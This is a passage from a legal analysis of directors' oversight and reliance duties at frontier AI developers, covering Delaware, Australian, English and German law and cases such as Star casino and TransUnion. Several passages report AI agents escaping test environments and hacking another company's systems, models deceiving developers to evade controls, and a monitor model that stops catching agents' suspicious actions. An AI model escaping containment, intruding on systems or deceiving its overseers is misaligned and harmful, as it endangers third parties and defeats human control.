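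For now, a shareholder who can't point to a broken law will probably lose. The most likely exception is a case where a developer's directors knew that a danger could kill people but made no arrangement to hear about it.

AI may also weaken the point about criminals. A developer can say, as SolarWinds did, that somebody else committed the crime if an outsider misuses its model, but not if its own agents do the damage. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, with no outside criminal involved. It is harder to say whether the developer itself broke a law, because computer-crime statutes generally require intent and were written with human intruders in mind.

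### How a new statute changes the answer

A legislature can turn a business risk into a legal compliance risk by telling companies what they must do about it. Jenner & Block's *Evolving Caremark Duties Related to Cybersecurity Risks* concludes from SolarWinds that directors should make sure their company follows any binding cybersecurity rules that apply to it. The same reasoning applies to AI, where several laws now bind frontier developers.

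| Measure | Date | Whom it binds | What a board could fail to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Whether the company publishes a safety framework and follows it, reports critical safety incidents, and sends the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models |
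| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Whether the company publishes and follows a safety framework, and reports safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Whether the company evaluates those models, reduces the risks, reports serious incidents and keeps the models secure |
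| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Published July 2025 | Only companies that sign it | Whether the company keeps the code's more detailed commitments, which help it show that it complies with the Act |

Other state laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, likewise matter to a Delaware court only from the date they take effect, and only for the companies and duties they specify.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU presumes a model has the "high impact capabilities" that signal systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can therefore owe safety duties in Europe for a model that California's law doesn't cover. A Delaware court would probably count a knowing breach of European law as law-breaking too, since it exposes the company to fines.

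SB 53 matters to directors mainly because it makes a large developer's own promises enforceable. The company writes its own framework, but breaks the law if it publishes the framework and then doesn't follow it. In the earlier example, the banker's company released a model before its testers had finished checking for one kind of cyberattack. If the company is large enough and its framework promised that check, the release was illegal. A shareholder would still have to prove the banker's bad faith, but could at least point to a broken law. Without that promise, the same release with the same consequences may have been lawful.

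This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because every firm promise is a rule the company can break. Directors who review a new draft should ask why a promise has weakened, for example from "we will test for this before release" to "we aim to test for this where appropriate".

The duty to report incidents depends less on what the company chooses to promise. According to a Stanford Law School post, SB 53's critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A board that has no way of hearing about such an incident can't know whether the company reported it to the state. SB 53 also protects employees who raise such concerns. The post argues that, for developers covered by SB 53, the board's duty now rests on compliance with a statute as well as on how central safety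 is to the business.

Still, these laws mostly require companies to write plans, publish them and report on them. None of the duties in the table forbids a company to release a model merely because it is dangerous. In SolarWinds, the court did not treat a rule about disclosure as a rule about security, and an AI developer's directors could make a similar argument. If the company published everything it had to, followed a weak framework and reported the disaster on time, shareholders would again have to base their case on business risk.

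Voluntary standards help them even less. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is guidance, like the stock exchange's guide in SolarWinds, and the accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force through negligence suits. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, and common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, cargo was lost because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. An injured person might similarly argue that a developer should have run a cheap test that NIST recommends. But she would be suing the company, and its carelessness doesn't show that its directors acted in bad faith.

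### The first suits over AI

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim over AI risk. Shareholders have since brought such claims in other courts, over a different kind of harm.

In November 2026 a shareholder of Alphabet, Google's parent company, brought a derivative suit in a federal court in California. According to Eslinger (2026), the suit mainly alleges that the board is ignoring red flags that the company misleads the public and unlawfully trains AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints, and that the result is a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data. These allegations come from a new complaint and do not concern models that injure people or attack computers.

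Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* describes a suit by seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators, who say that Google extracted voiceprints from thousands of hours of recorded speech without the written consent that an Illinois statute requires. If their claim is right, Google broke a specific law, and the shareholder needs to show only that the directors knew and did nothing. That would be hard, but the shareholder would avoid the question that Glasscock left open.

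In a similar suit, a shareholder alleged in August that Apple's directors and executives knowingly used copyrighted material to develop the company's AI services, and knew that this unlawful strategy could lead to lawsuits (Konnath, 2026, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). The Apple and Alphabet shareholders both accuse directors of tolerating illegality, a claim that Delaware precedent favours. Alphabet is a Delaware company, so a federal judge in California would apply Delaware's rules to its directors. Apple is incorporated in California, so a ruling on its board would be less informative about Delaware law.

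### What if the victims are outsiders?

A derivative suit recovers only the company's losses, even when a disaster hurt other people far more. If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital, a shareholder can sue the directors over the company's settlement, fines and lost customers, but not over the patients' injuries. The patients can sue the company, and the state may act on the public's behalf.

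California is trying the second route. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this was an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman says the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

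No court has ruled on these allegations. Bonta wants an order that would change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to the International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state has named OpenAI's foundation and its operating company as defendants, but no directors so far. It has also listed 100 placeholders for parties it may name later.

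A suit like this can still lead to claims against directors. If OpenAI had to pay, a shareholder could try to recover the company's loss from directors who had acted in bad faith. The size of that loss may have little to do with the danger. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI itself reported to his office more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. Courts can count violations in other ways, and an order to give up profits could cost far more, but the penalty alone wouldn't worry a large AI company's board.

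The mismatch is worst for the largest disasters. Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cause more damage than the whole industry can pay for. A company can't lose more than its assets, and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Directors who think only about the company therefore have no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one that would do 50 times as much damage, though the difference would matter greatly to the people affected.

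Some AI developers have adopted a legal form that lets directors take into account AI risks that break no law. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, such as developing AI safely. In Delaware, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the stated benefit, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. OpenAI said in 2025 that its for-profit arm would become one, as Anthropic and xAI had, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. OpenAI's operating company is now called OpenAI Group PBC.

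A director of an ordinary company who wants to delay a profitable model to protect the public can usually justify the delay by citing the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to the company's reputation. In a public benefit corporation, she can cite public safety as a reason in itself, which helps when the potential harm is large but the company is unlikely to have to pay for it.

The form gives directors more freedom than obligation, though. They satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of personal interest and not plainly irrational, and a board could meet that standard while giving safety very little weight. Only shareholders, not the strangers, can sue to enforce the duty, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. At the $300 billion value OpenAI had reported by April 2025, a 2% stake was worth $6 billion.

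The ordinary oversight duty also applies to these boards, and the charter might make it harder to avoid. If a company's stated purpose is to develop AI safely, its directors can hardly claim they thought safety was a side issue for managers. That would help a shareholder show that the risk was mission-critical, but she would still have to prove bad faith. The charter also wouldn't establish a violation of law, which was missing in SolarWinds.

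## When may directors rely on what management tells them?

Even a good reporting system mostly gives directors management's account of the risks, and they have to take much of it on trust. The law allows this within limits that vary by country. A Delaware director who carelessly trusts a wrong report will rarely be held liable, while an Australian court can fine a director for the same mistake and ban her from running companies.

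### What Delaware's statute protects

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith upon" several kinds of information (quoted in Shareholder Forum, 2014). To be protected, a director must meet all of the rule's conditions.

The section covers directors and members of board committees when they act as directors. It doesn't mention officers, so a chief executive who carelessly tells the board that a model passed a test can't use the section to excuse that report.

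The director must actually have relied on the information in question. The banker in the earlier example could claim to have relied on the two-page summary of the safety report, but not on the pages she never opened.

A director may rely on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements that somebody presented to the company, including orally. But if management tells the board nothing about an incident, she has no statement to rely on, which is another reason for compulsory reporting.

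The statement can come from an officer, an employee or a board committee. If it comes from anyone else, such as an external evaluator, the director must also reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence, and someone acting for the company must have selected the person with reasonable care. An evaluator that is good at testing whether models can write malicious software may know little about biological weapons, so a director should be careful about relying on it for both. The text doesn't require the expert to be independent of management, though, and management may do the selecting. The same conditions appear in section 172, a parallel rule for directors who approve dividends, reproduced in Justia's *Liability of directors and committee members as to dividends or stock redemption* (2020).

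Finally, the director must rely in good faith. In *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, Uebler describes a defence for directors who relied reasonably and in good faith, and argues that it should also cover directors with a personal interest in the decision.

"Fully protected" may overstate the protection directors receive. The law firm Skadden (2014) thought a conscientious director should be safe from both damages and the reputational harm of a court finding that she breached her duty. It warned that the Delaware decision *Rural Metro* describes the protection in a way that falls short of this.

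Section 141(e) gives most Delaware directors a third layer of protection, behind the business judgment rule and the usual exculpation clause. It adds little against an oversight claim, because a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a director who honestly relied on a report acted in bad faith. It matters more when a director lacks one of the other protections, such as when the company's charter has no exculpation clause.

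### Six ways to lose the protection

Disney hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995. He left after 14 months with severance worth about $140 million, and shareholders sued the directors. The board had approved his contract on the advice of a pay expert, Graef Crystal, but according to the complaint, nobody had calculated what the company would owe if Ovitz left early.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the complaint, though it let the shareholders try again with better facts. It also explained how a shareholder could defeat directors' reliance on an expert. The complaint would have to allege specific facts showing, for example, that:

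- the directors did not in fact rely on the expert
- they did not rely in good faith
- they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence
- the company chose the expert without reasonable care, and the directors were to blame for that
- the directors failed to consider something so obvious, important and easy to find out that they were grossly negligent whatever the expert said
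- the decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud

The first four are largely the opposites of the statute's own conditions. The fifth makes directors responsible for noticing some of the gaps in the advice they get. Disney's shareholders could plausibly point to the missing severance figure as such a gap. The court accepted that the figure was important and that someone could have calculated it, but that wasn't enough to overcome the board's reliance on Crystal. The shareholders later got a trial, and the directors won.

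The fifth ground gives an AI developer's directors an incentive not to learn how safety evaluations work. Suppose a safety report covers last month's version of a model, and engineers have since connected the model to the internet. A director who was once a finance chief can see that the report might be out of date, as she would with old accounts. She is much less likely to see that the testers gave the model too few attempts at each task. More technical omissions are harder to call obvious, so a director who never learns how evaluations work may be better protected than one who does. The German and English rules described below partly correct this problem.

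### A twenty-minute presentation

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the decision that helped bring about exculpation clauses, is the standard example of reliance that failed. Jerome Van Gorkom was chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, a railway car leasing company. He negotiated a sale at $55 a share, when the shares had been trading below $40, and called a board meeting for a Saturday with one day's notice.

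Van Gorkom spoke for about twenty minutes. The directors had no written summary of the deal and no valuation of the company, and the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study it. The finance chief told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices, and nobody asked him why. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement without reading it that evening, at a social event for the opening of the Chicago opera season.

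The directors argued that section 141(e) allowed them to rely on the two officers. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that an oral report could qualify, but said the report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom didn't know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing. The finance chief had examined whether a buyer could finance a purchase at certain prices, not what the company was worth, and a director who asked about his range would have learned this. The court found the directors grossly negligent by a vote of three to two, and they later settled for $23.5 million.

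The dissenting judges had a point, since the directors were experienced businesspeople who knew the company and had accepted a price far above the market price. The usual exculpation clause would now protect such a board from damages. But the case shows that a senior officer's confident statement may be worth little. If a chief executive tells an AI developer's board that a model "passed its safety tests", the directors should at least find out whether he has read the results and whether the tests addressed the danger that worries the board.

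### When trust goes stale

Reliance that was reasonable at first may stop being reasonable. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, law professor Matera (2026) argues that reliance on officers, experts or suppliers under section 141(e) "must be informed and periodically reassessed". He writes mainly about companies that use AI to look for problems, for example by screening transactions or filtering employees' complaints. Such tools affect which problems managers and directors hear about.

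Matera doesn't think AI changes the legal standard, but directors do have to know where the company uses AI tools to manage risk and why those tools matter. He recommends a named manager responsible for each system, regular reports to the board or a committee, periodic reviews of how well the system works, and a way for anomalies to reach the directors. Relying on a tool may give directors little protection if the board never reconsiders whether to trust it.

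A failed detector doesn't prove bad faith, he notes, because directors can't consciously ignore a warning that never appeared. But there may be signs that the detector has stopped working. In a hypothetical example, an AI developer uses one model to monitor its agents, and it flags about 40 suspicious actions a month. The company then runs ten times as many agents, but the monitor still flags about 40. Each agent may be taking fewer suspicious actions, or the monitor may be missing more of them. A director who keeps relying on the number without asking about it is no longer doing so in an informed way.

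The text of section 141(e) does not require periodic reassessment, and Matera's argument remains untested because no Delaware court has ruled on the oversight of AI risk. Still, it seems a fair extension of the existing rule. A director who relies on an expert must reasonably believe at the time that the expert is competent on the subject, and a belief that was reasonable two models ago may not be now. At a frontier developer, reassessing the expert's competence before each major release would make more sense than doing so once a year.

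### Where carelessness is enough

Directors can be held liable more easily in Australia. Section 180(1) of the Corporations Act requires a director to show the care and diligence of a reasonable person who held the same office and responsibilities in that company's circumstances. The corporate regulator, ASIC, can sue directors without any shareholder's help and ask a court to fine them, ban them or both. It doesn't have to prove gross negligence or bad faith.

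Australia's business judgment rule is also narrow. It protects only a conscious decision to act or not to act, and doesn't cover ongoing monitoring of the company, according to Mondaq's *Governance Accountability After ASIC v Bekier & Ors*. The rule therefore doesn't protect a director who never thought about safeguards.

This makes reliance a more important defence. Section 189 of the Act covers information and advice from four sources: employees whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent, outside experts within their field, other directors or officers within their authority, and board committees on which the director doesn't serve. She must rely in good faith and only after making an independent assessment of what she was told, taking into account her knowledge of the company and how complex it is. If she meets these conditions, the court presumes that her reliance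 was reasonable unless the other side proves otherwise.

Unlike Australia's statute, Delaware's does not expressly require an independent assessment. The Australian requirement decided *ASIC v Healey* (2011), a case against the directors of Centro, an owner of shopping centres. Centro's 2007 accounts classified about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term, although it was due within a year, and left out large guarantees. The directors had approved the accounts after management prepared them and an outside auditor reviewed them. Nobody suggested that the directors were dishonest.

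Justice John Middleton still found that the directors had breached their duties. Approving the accounts was the board's own responsibility, and the directors knew enough about Centro's debts to notice the mistake if they had read the accounts carefully. They could use management's and the auditor's work, but not as a substitute for their own attention. Having too much to read was no excuse, he said, because a board can control the information it receives. The non-executives received no fine or ban.

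Centro suggests that directors must compare a safety report with what they already know. If they know that engineers finished the model on Friday, and the report describes two months of tests on the finished model, they should ask how that is possible. Centro doesn't mean that directors must find mistakes in an evaluation, because a safety report is much harder to read than a balance sheet.

### The Star casino case

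Fifteen years later, in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), ASIC tried to hold directors of Star Entertainment liable for trusting management about a much less visible risk. Star ran casinos in Sydney and Queensland. Some of its most valuable customers came through junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and often lend them money to gamble. Criminals can use junkets to launder money. The largest junket, Suncity, brought Star A$5.9 billion of turnover in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*.

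ASIC sued seven non-executive directors and four executives. HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) sets out the facts in detail. In November 2017 and February 2018, the directors passed two resolutions raising the credit limits of two junket operators, Mr Qin and Suncity's Mr Chau, who were both long-standing customers. They passed the resolutions by circulation, meaning each director approved them separately, without a meeting. ASIC said the directors should have used these occasions to ask whether dealing with the two men put Star's casino licences at risk.

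After the first resolution, one director asked for a paper on Qin. It arrived in the December 2017 board pack, which was 235 pages long. According to a background check in an appendix, Qin had reportedly been detained in China in 2012 over alleged money laundering. The paper itself did not draw the board's attention to this.

In May 2018 KPMG told Star that its money-laundering risk was high and that it had no documented method for assessing the risk from junkets. Lawyers Weekly reports that KPMG also found Star made only limited checks on junket operators. The directors received a summary that left out these deficiencies and mentioned "management agreed actions" for each recommendation. A long 2019 board paper made a subtle reference to compliance "concerns" in Salon 95, Suncity's private gaming room. Executives already knew that people there were swapping large amounts of cash for chips.

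Justice Michael Lee cleared all seven non-executives. He thought that when they passed the resolutions, they could reasonably ask whether the two operators were creditworthy without demanding new checks on their honesty. A report for the state casino regulator in December 2016 had found Star's controls adequate, and a 2017 review by the federal anti-money-laundering agency was positive. A reasonable non-executive would have assumed that management was still handling the risk and would raise any serious problem.

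Lee also considered it irrelevant what a careful director would have done with information these directors didn't have, according to the judgment's summary in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*. ASIC had accused the executives of keeping the risks from the board, and the board of failing to act on the same risks. Hall & Wilcox's *Star decision sends powerful warning to management and boards across Australia* calls this approach paradoxical and says it undermined the case against the directors. McCormick had a similar reason for dismissing the red-flags claim against Teligent's directors, whose managers had allegedly played down the FDA's findings.

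Lee was therefore willing to let directors take some reassurance from management's silence, even though a reliance statute like section 189 covers only information that someone gave them. According to Mondaq, the judgment allows this only while directors have no reason to doubt management's honesty or competence. Once there are warning signs, they have to inquire.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026), Lee wrote that clearing the directors "did not involve any endorsement" of how the board had governed Star, and that the outcome reflected the case ASIC had pleaded. With one limited exception, none of the directors had followed up the risks as rigorously as one might expect. They also chose not to testify, and parts of what happened at their meetings remain unclear because the minutes were thin.

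The hardest part of the outcome to explain is that nobody was liable for missing the report of Qin's detention in the 235-page pack, even though Lee said directors were responsible for information in a pack of several hundred pages. This is partly because the pack arrived after the board had raised Qin's credit limit. The way ASIC framed its claims may explain the rest, and a regulator with a better-drafted case might win on similar facts. Parliament has also made such a case easier when the business is covered by the money-laundering laws, because boards of those businesses have had a positive duty to inquire into compliance since 31 March 2026.

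A frontier developer's directors would have a weaker argument than Star's directors for trusting old assurances. Star's business in late 2017 was much the same as when outside reviewers had examined it a year or so earlier, but a year-old review of a developer's controls may concern models it no longer sells. If management circulates a resolution to give a new model to a large customer, with a revenue forecast but no safety paper, the directors shouldn't treat it as a purely commercial decision.

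### Why the executives lost

*ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) reports that Lee upheld four of the seven claims against the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and all three against the general counsel, Paula Martin. Both knew important things that the board didn't. In May 2018 Bekier received an email about the cash in Salon 95, and it was later forwarded to Martin. In June 2019 Martin received a Hong Kong Jockey Club report that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises", but she did not pass it on.

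The board asked for information that year after the press reported organised crime at Crown, a rival casino company. Martin removed the material about Suncity and Chau from a colleague's draft of the board paper. She later argued that she did not have to report more than the board had requested. She also said that informing the board was the chief executive's job, and that she did not read emails she was only copied in on.

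Lee rejected the idea that she could leave the matter to Bekier. Her duty was to the company, she could reach the board directly through its chairman, and her legal training should have helped her recognise risks that her colleagues missed. If she knew about a serious risk that she knew the board was unaware of, she had to tell the directors, but he did not think she had to recommend that Star stop dealing with the junkets. That distinction would help a developer's general counsel or safety chief, who may not feel entitled to oppose a release but can still make sure that the directors see the results.

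The remaining claims concerned Star's bank. China UnionPay didn't allow customers to use its cards for gambling, but Star's customers did so anyway. In November 2019 Star sent the bank an email about this, which Martin had approved and Lee called "badly misleading". Bekier later saw a warning letter from the bank and didn't investigate.

In June 2026 Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. He fined Martin A$400,000, banned her for seven years, and ordered the two to pay 45% of ASIC's costs (ASIC, *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*). Two other executives had admitted breaches before the trial and received much lighter penalties. The chief casino officer got a A$180,000 fine and an 18-month ban, and the finance chief got a A$60,000 fine and a nine-month ban.

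Bekier and Martin both appealed on 14 July. *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Martin is challenging the findings about her duty to disclose. On 10 August she obtained a stay, so she doesn't have to pay her fine while the appeal is pending, according to Mondaq's *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*. The appeals could change what executives have to tell a board, but they won't affect the seven non-executive directors, because ASIC said it would not appeal against the dismissal of its case against them.

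### Can AI read the board papers?

Long board packs are an obvious reason for directors to use AI. According to a Mondaq note for employers on the case, Lee complained of "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps masquerading as board packs" and said Middleton's advice in Centro seemed to have been ignored. Star's directors sometimes received the papers moments before a meeting.

Lee then discussed AI at some length, although nobody in the case had used it. His remarks don't bind other courts, but Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, call this the first Australian case to deal with directors' use of AI. According to Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026), Lee saw considerable potential for AI to help directors cope with too much information, provided that they used it openly. He wanted boards to adopt a formal policy instead of tolerating what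 he called "shadow" use.

He didn't accept an AI summary as a replacement for reading the papers. Directors have to read and question the material and make ethical judgments themselves, and management has to write papers that a person can digest without AI. In May 2026 Andrew Bell, the chief justice of New South Wales, likewise warned that directors who rely on AI without prudent oversight won't escape liability (Wilson, 2026, *NSW Chief Judge Says Don't Assume Safe Harbour Covers AI*).

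Maddocks thinks Lee's view on judgment partly reflects how badly current models reason. That would be a poor basis for a legal rule, because the models keep improving. A better reason for caution is that the manager or software summarising the papers controls what the directors notice. The reliance statutes also don't clearly cover software. Section 141(e) refers to officers, employees, committees and "any other person", and an AI model is none of these.

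An AI model might well have found Qin's detention in the appendix. A director who read the pack herself and also used a model to check it would have been more likely to ask about the detention.

### Supervising delegates and checking advisers

England has no equivalent of section 141(e). Its courts ask whether a director used reasonable care, skill and diligence. The leading account of delegation comes from the collapse of Barings, a London bank, in 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had hidden his losses of more than £800 million. He could hide them because he ran both the trading and the back office that recorded and settled the trades. An internal audit had warned about this arrangement the year before.

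In *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999), the government sought to disqualify several executives of Barings bank from acting as company directors. Justice Jonathan Parker set out three principles, which the Court of Appeal later approved. First, directors have a continuing duty to know and understand enough about the business to do their jobs. Second, they may delegate work and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise that work. Third, how much supervision the law requires depends on the facts, including the director's own role.

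Under the first principle, ignorance doesn't protect directors. One of the Barings executives was responsible for Leeson's trading but could hardly supervise it, because he didn't understand how it could produce such large profits at supposedly low risk. The case concerned executives, and a court would expect less detailed supervision from a non-executive. But the board of a frontier developer could look for the same weakness in its own company, such as an officer who runs the evaluations, decides which results count and writes the board's report, with nobody to catch her mistakes.

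German law is stricter about experts. German public companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, whose members are closest to non-executive directors. In its ISION ruling of September 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the liability of a member of each board after the company ISION had issued new shares in a way the law didn't allow. The court explained when a board member who lacks legal expertise may rely on legal advice:

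- he gave the adviser a full account of the company's situation and the necessary documents
- the adviser was independent and qualified to answer that particular question
- he carefully checked whether the advice was plausible

In a 2015 decision, the same court said that a board member checking the plausibility of advice should see whether the adviser had and used all the necessary information, and whether the advice is consistent and answers the questions that would occur to a layperson. The check doesn't require a second legal opinion. The court also said that an adviser is independent if nobody told him what conclusion to reach. An employee might therefore qualify.

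ISION concerned legal advice, but its test would work well for a safety report. A director doesn't need to know how to build a test in order to ask whether the testers had the right version of the model, whether management tried to influence the result, and whether the conclusion matches the findings. Page 61 of the banker's report would fail that check, because a model can't have passed a test that nobody finished. (Directors can use more searching methods, but the German minimum asks only for a careful reading.)

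The ruling also held that a supervisory board member with professional expertise must use it. A machine-learning researcher on a developer's board might therefore be liable for missing a flaw that the banker could be excused for missing. This could discourage experts from joining boards, which would make boards worse at finding flaws.

The banker's legal position depends heavily on where her company is incorporated. In Delaware, she would almost certainly owe no damages. In Australia, the regulator, ASIC, could argue that she made no independent assessment because she read only the summary. An English court would ask whether she had shown reasonable care, but it could disqualify her only if her conduct made her unfit to be a director. In Germany, she would have to prove that she had been careful, which would be hard if she asked no questions at the meeting.

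| Jurisdiction | When directors may rely | What ends the protection | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware (section 141(e), *Brehm*, *Van Gorkom*) | They rely in good faith on company records, or on statements from officers, employees or committees. For outside experts, they must also reasonably believe in the expert's competence, and someone must have chosen the expert carefully. | Blind reliance, bad faith, careless selection of the expert, or an omission so obvious that missing it is grossly negligent. Matera would add a failure to reassess. | The shareholder, who must allege specific facts |
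| Australia (section 189, Centro, *Bekier*) | They rely in good faith on competent employees, experts, other officers or committees, after making an independent assessment. | Reasons to doubt management's honesty or competence, other warning signals, or a matter that needs the board's own attention, such as the accounts. | The director must show that she met the conditions. The other side must then prove that relying was unreasonable. |
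| England (Barings) | They may delegate and trust others to a reasonable extent, if they understand the business well enough to supervise. | A failure to supervise, or too little knowledge of the business to do so. | The party bringing the case |
| Germany (ISION) | They give a qualified and independent adviser all the necessary information, then check that the advice is plausible. | Missing information, an adviser under instructions, unanswered obvious questions, or expertise of the director's own that she failed to use. | The director, who must prove that she took due care |

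## What is a red flag, and what must directors do when they see one?

Directors can't keep relying on management's account once they have seen evidence that something is badly wrong. Delaware courts call such evidence a red flag. Directors who see one and consciously do nothing can be liable even if their reporting system is excellent. A good system can make it easier to bring a claim against them, because the warning will be in the board's own papers.

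### What a shareholder has to show

*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) collects the tests Delaware judges use for these claims. A shareholder must show that a warning reached the directors, that it was clear enough to require action, that they did not respond in good faith, and that the company then suffered the kind of harm the warning indicated.

Courts often say that a red flag must be waved in the directors' faces or placed where a careful observer would see it. Managers' knowledge of a problem doesn't count as the directors' own, so the red-flags claim against Teligent's directors failed while the one against two of its officers went ahead.

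The warning must be very clear because its clarity is often the best evidence of what the directors were thinking. Conscious disregard means that a director knew her duty required her to act and chose not to. Board minutes rarely record such a choice, so a judge asks whether the warning created "a need to act so clear" that anyone who ignored it must have known she was neglecting her duty. A director who overlooked or misunderstood the warning was at most grossly negligent, which falls short of conscious disregard.

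Judges differ slightly on what a red flag must show. Zurn asks whether it showed that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", the courts' phrase for an event that badly damages a company. Will (2024), in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*, is stricter and requires legal violations so obvious and material that ignoring them amounts to bad faith. An AI danger that breaks no law could fit Zurn's wording but not Will's. The difference gives shareholders little to rely on, though, because Zurn also insists on separating business risk from legal risk. The danger needn't be mission-critical, since the *McDonald's* decision extended oversight duties to "key compliance risks" in general, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*.

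The later harm must also be similar enough to the problem in the warning that the board's inaction can count as a cause of the harm. For example, a report about loose tools in a factory is not a warning of accounting fraud.

A shareholder must usually allege specific facts on all these points before the case can proceed. She can ask to inspect the company's records first, as shareholders did at Clovis, TransUnion and Boeing. The board's slides and minutes are therefore most of the evidence on both sides.

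### Why a poor response is usually enough

Once directors know of a problem, the business judgment rule normally protects their decision about what to do. A court won't ask whether a better board would have acted faster or spent more.

In January 2017, TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, accepted an order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, which had found that the company misled people about its credit scores and moved customers from free or $1 offers into paid subscriptions. TransUnion paid a $3 million penalty, set aside $13.9 million for customers and later sent the regulator a plan for the remaining changes. TransUnion's outside lawyer, who had once worked in the regulator's enforcement division, advised that the company could wait to carry out the plan until the regulator said it had no objection. The general counsel passed this advice to the board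 at least five times.

The regulator never gave its approval. In May 2019 it wrote that TransUnion appeared to have broken the order and that the company had been bound by it all along. Further demands and warning letters followed, and in 2022 the regulator sued. The federal court refused to dismiss the suit and rejected the company's argument about waiting for approval.

The directors had received repeated written warnings from a regulator and had followed legal advice that a federal court later rejected, but Will dismissed the oversight claim, writing that "[i]mperfect compliance is not bad faith". TransUnion had removed the subscription offer from its website before the order took effect. After the 2019 letter, it hired different lawyers and put a group of senior managers in charge of compliance, and managers kept the directors informed throughout. Many of the remaining disputes were small,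 such as whether a notice could say "may not" instead of "not likely", or use a 19.63-point heading where the regulator wanted 24. On the legal advice, Will cited section 141(e) and thought it irrelevant whether the advice was correct.

Law firms sometimes make TransUnion sound more threatening than it is. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a series for company directors, cites the case to show that a board may be liable if it sets up a reporting system and doesn't follow up. That is a fair statement of the law, but the article doesn't mention that TransUnion's directors won.

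A slow response can be disloyal if the directors know the company is breaking the law in the meantime. Regions, a bank, charged illegal overdraft fees from at least August 2018 until July 2021. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (2025), the bank had received a complaint that its overdraft practices were illegal and settled it confidentially within two weeks. The regulator began asking questions in September 2020, and the bank kept charging the fees for another ten months. It eventually paid $191 million. A shareholder is trying to recover that sum from directors and officers, and the court let her oversight claim proceed. The Delaware Courts opinion quotes a passage about fully offsetting the revenue Regions expected to lose by ending the fees.

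TransUnion's directors had a lawyer's opinion that the company could wait, while Regions' directors allegedly allowed a practice they had reason to know was illegal. Courts will respect a board's decision to delay fixing a problem if the board honestly thinks there is time, but, as in *Massey*, they will not excuse a board that lets a violation continue for profit.

### The small print on Clovis's slides

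In 2014 the drug company Clovis Oncology had no products on the market, and its prospects depended largely on a lung-cancer drug, Roci. AstraZeneca had a rival drug, and the two companies were racing for sales estimated at $3 billion a year. The main result in Roci's clinical trial was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. Under the trial's protocol, the rules Clovis had adopted in advance, a patient counted towards that rate only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage.

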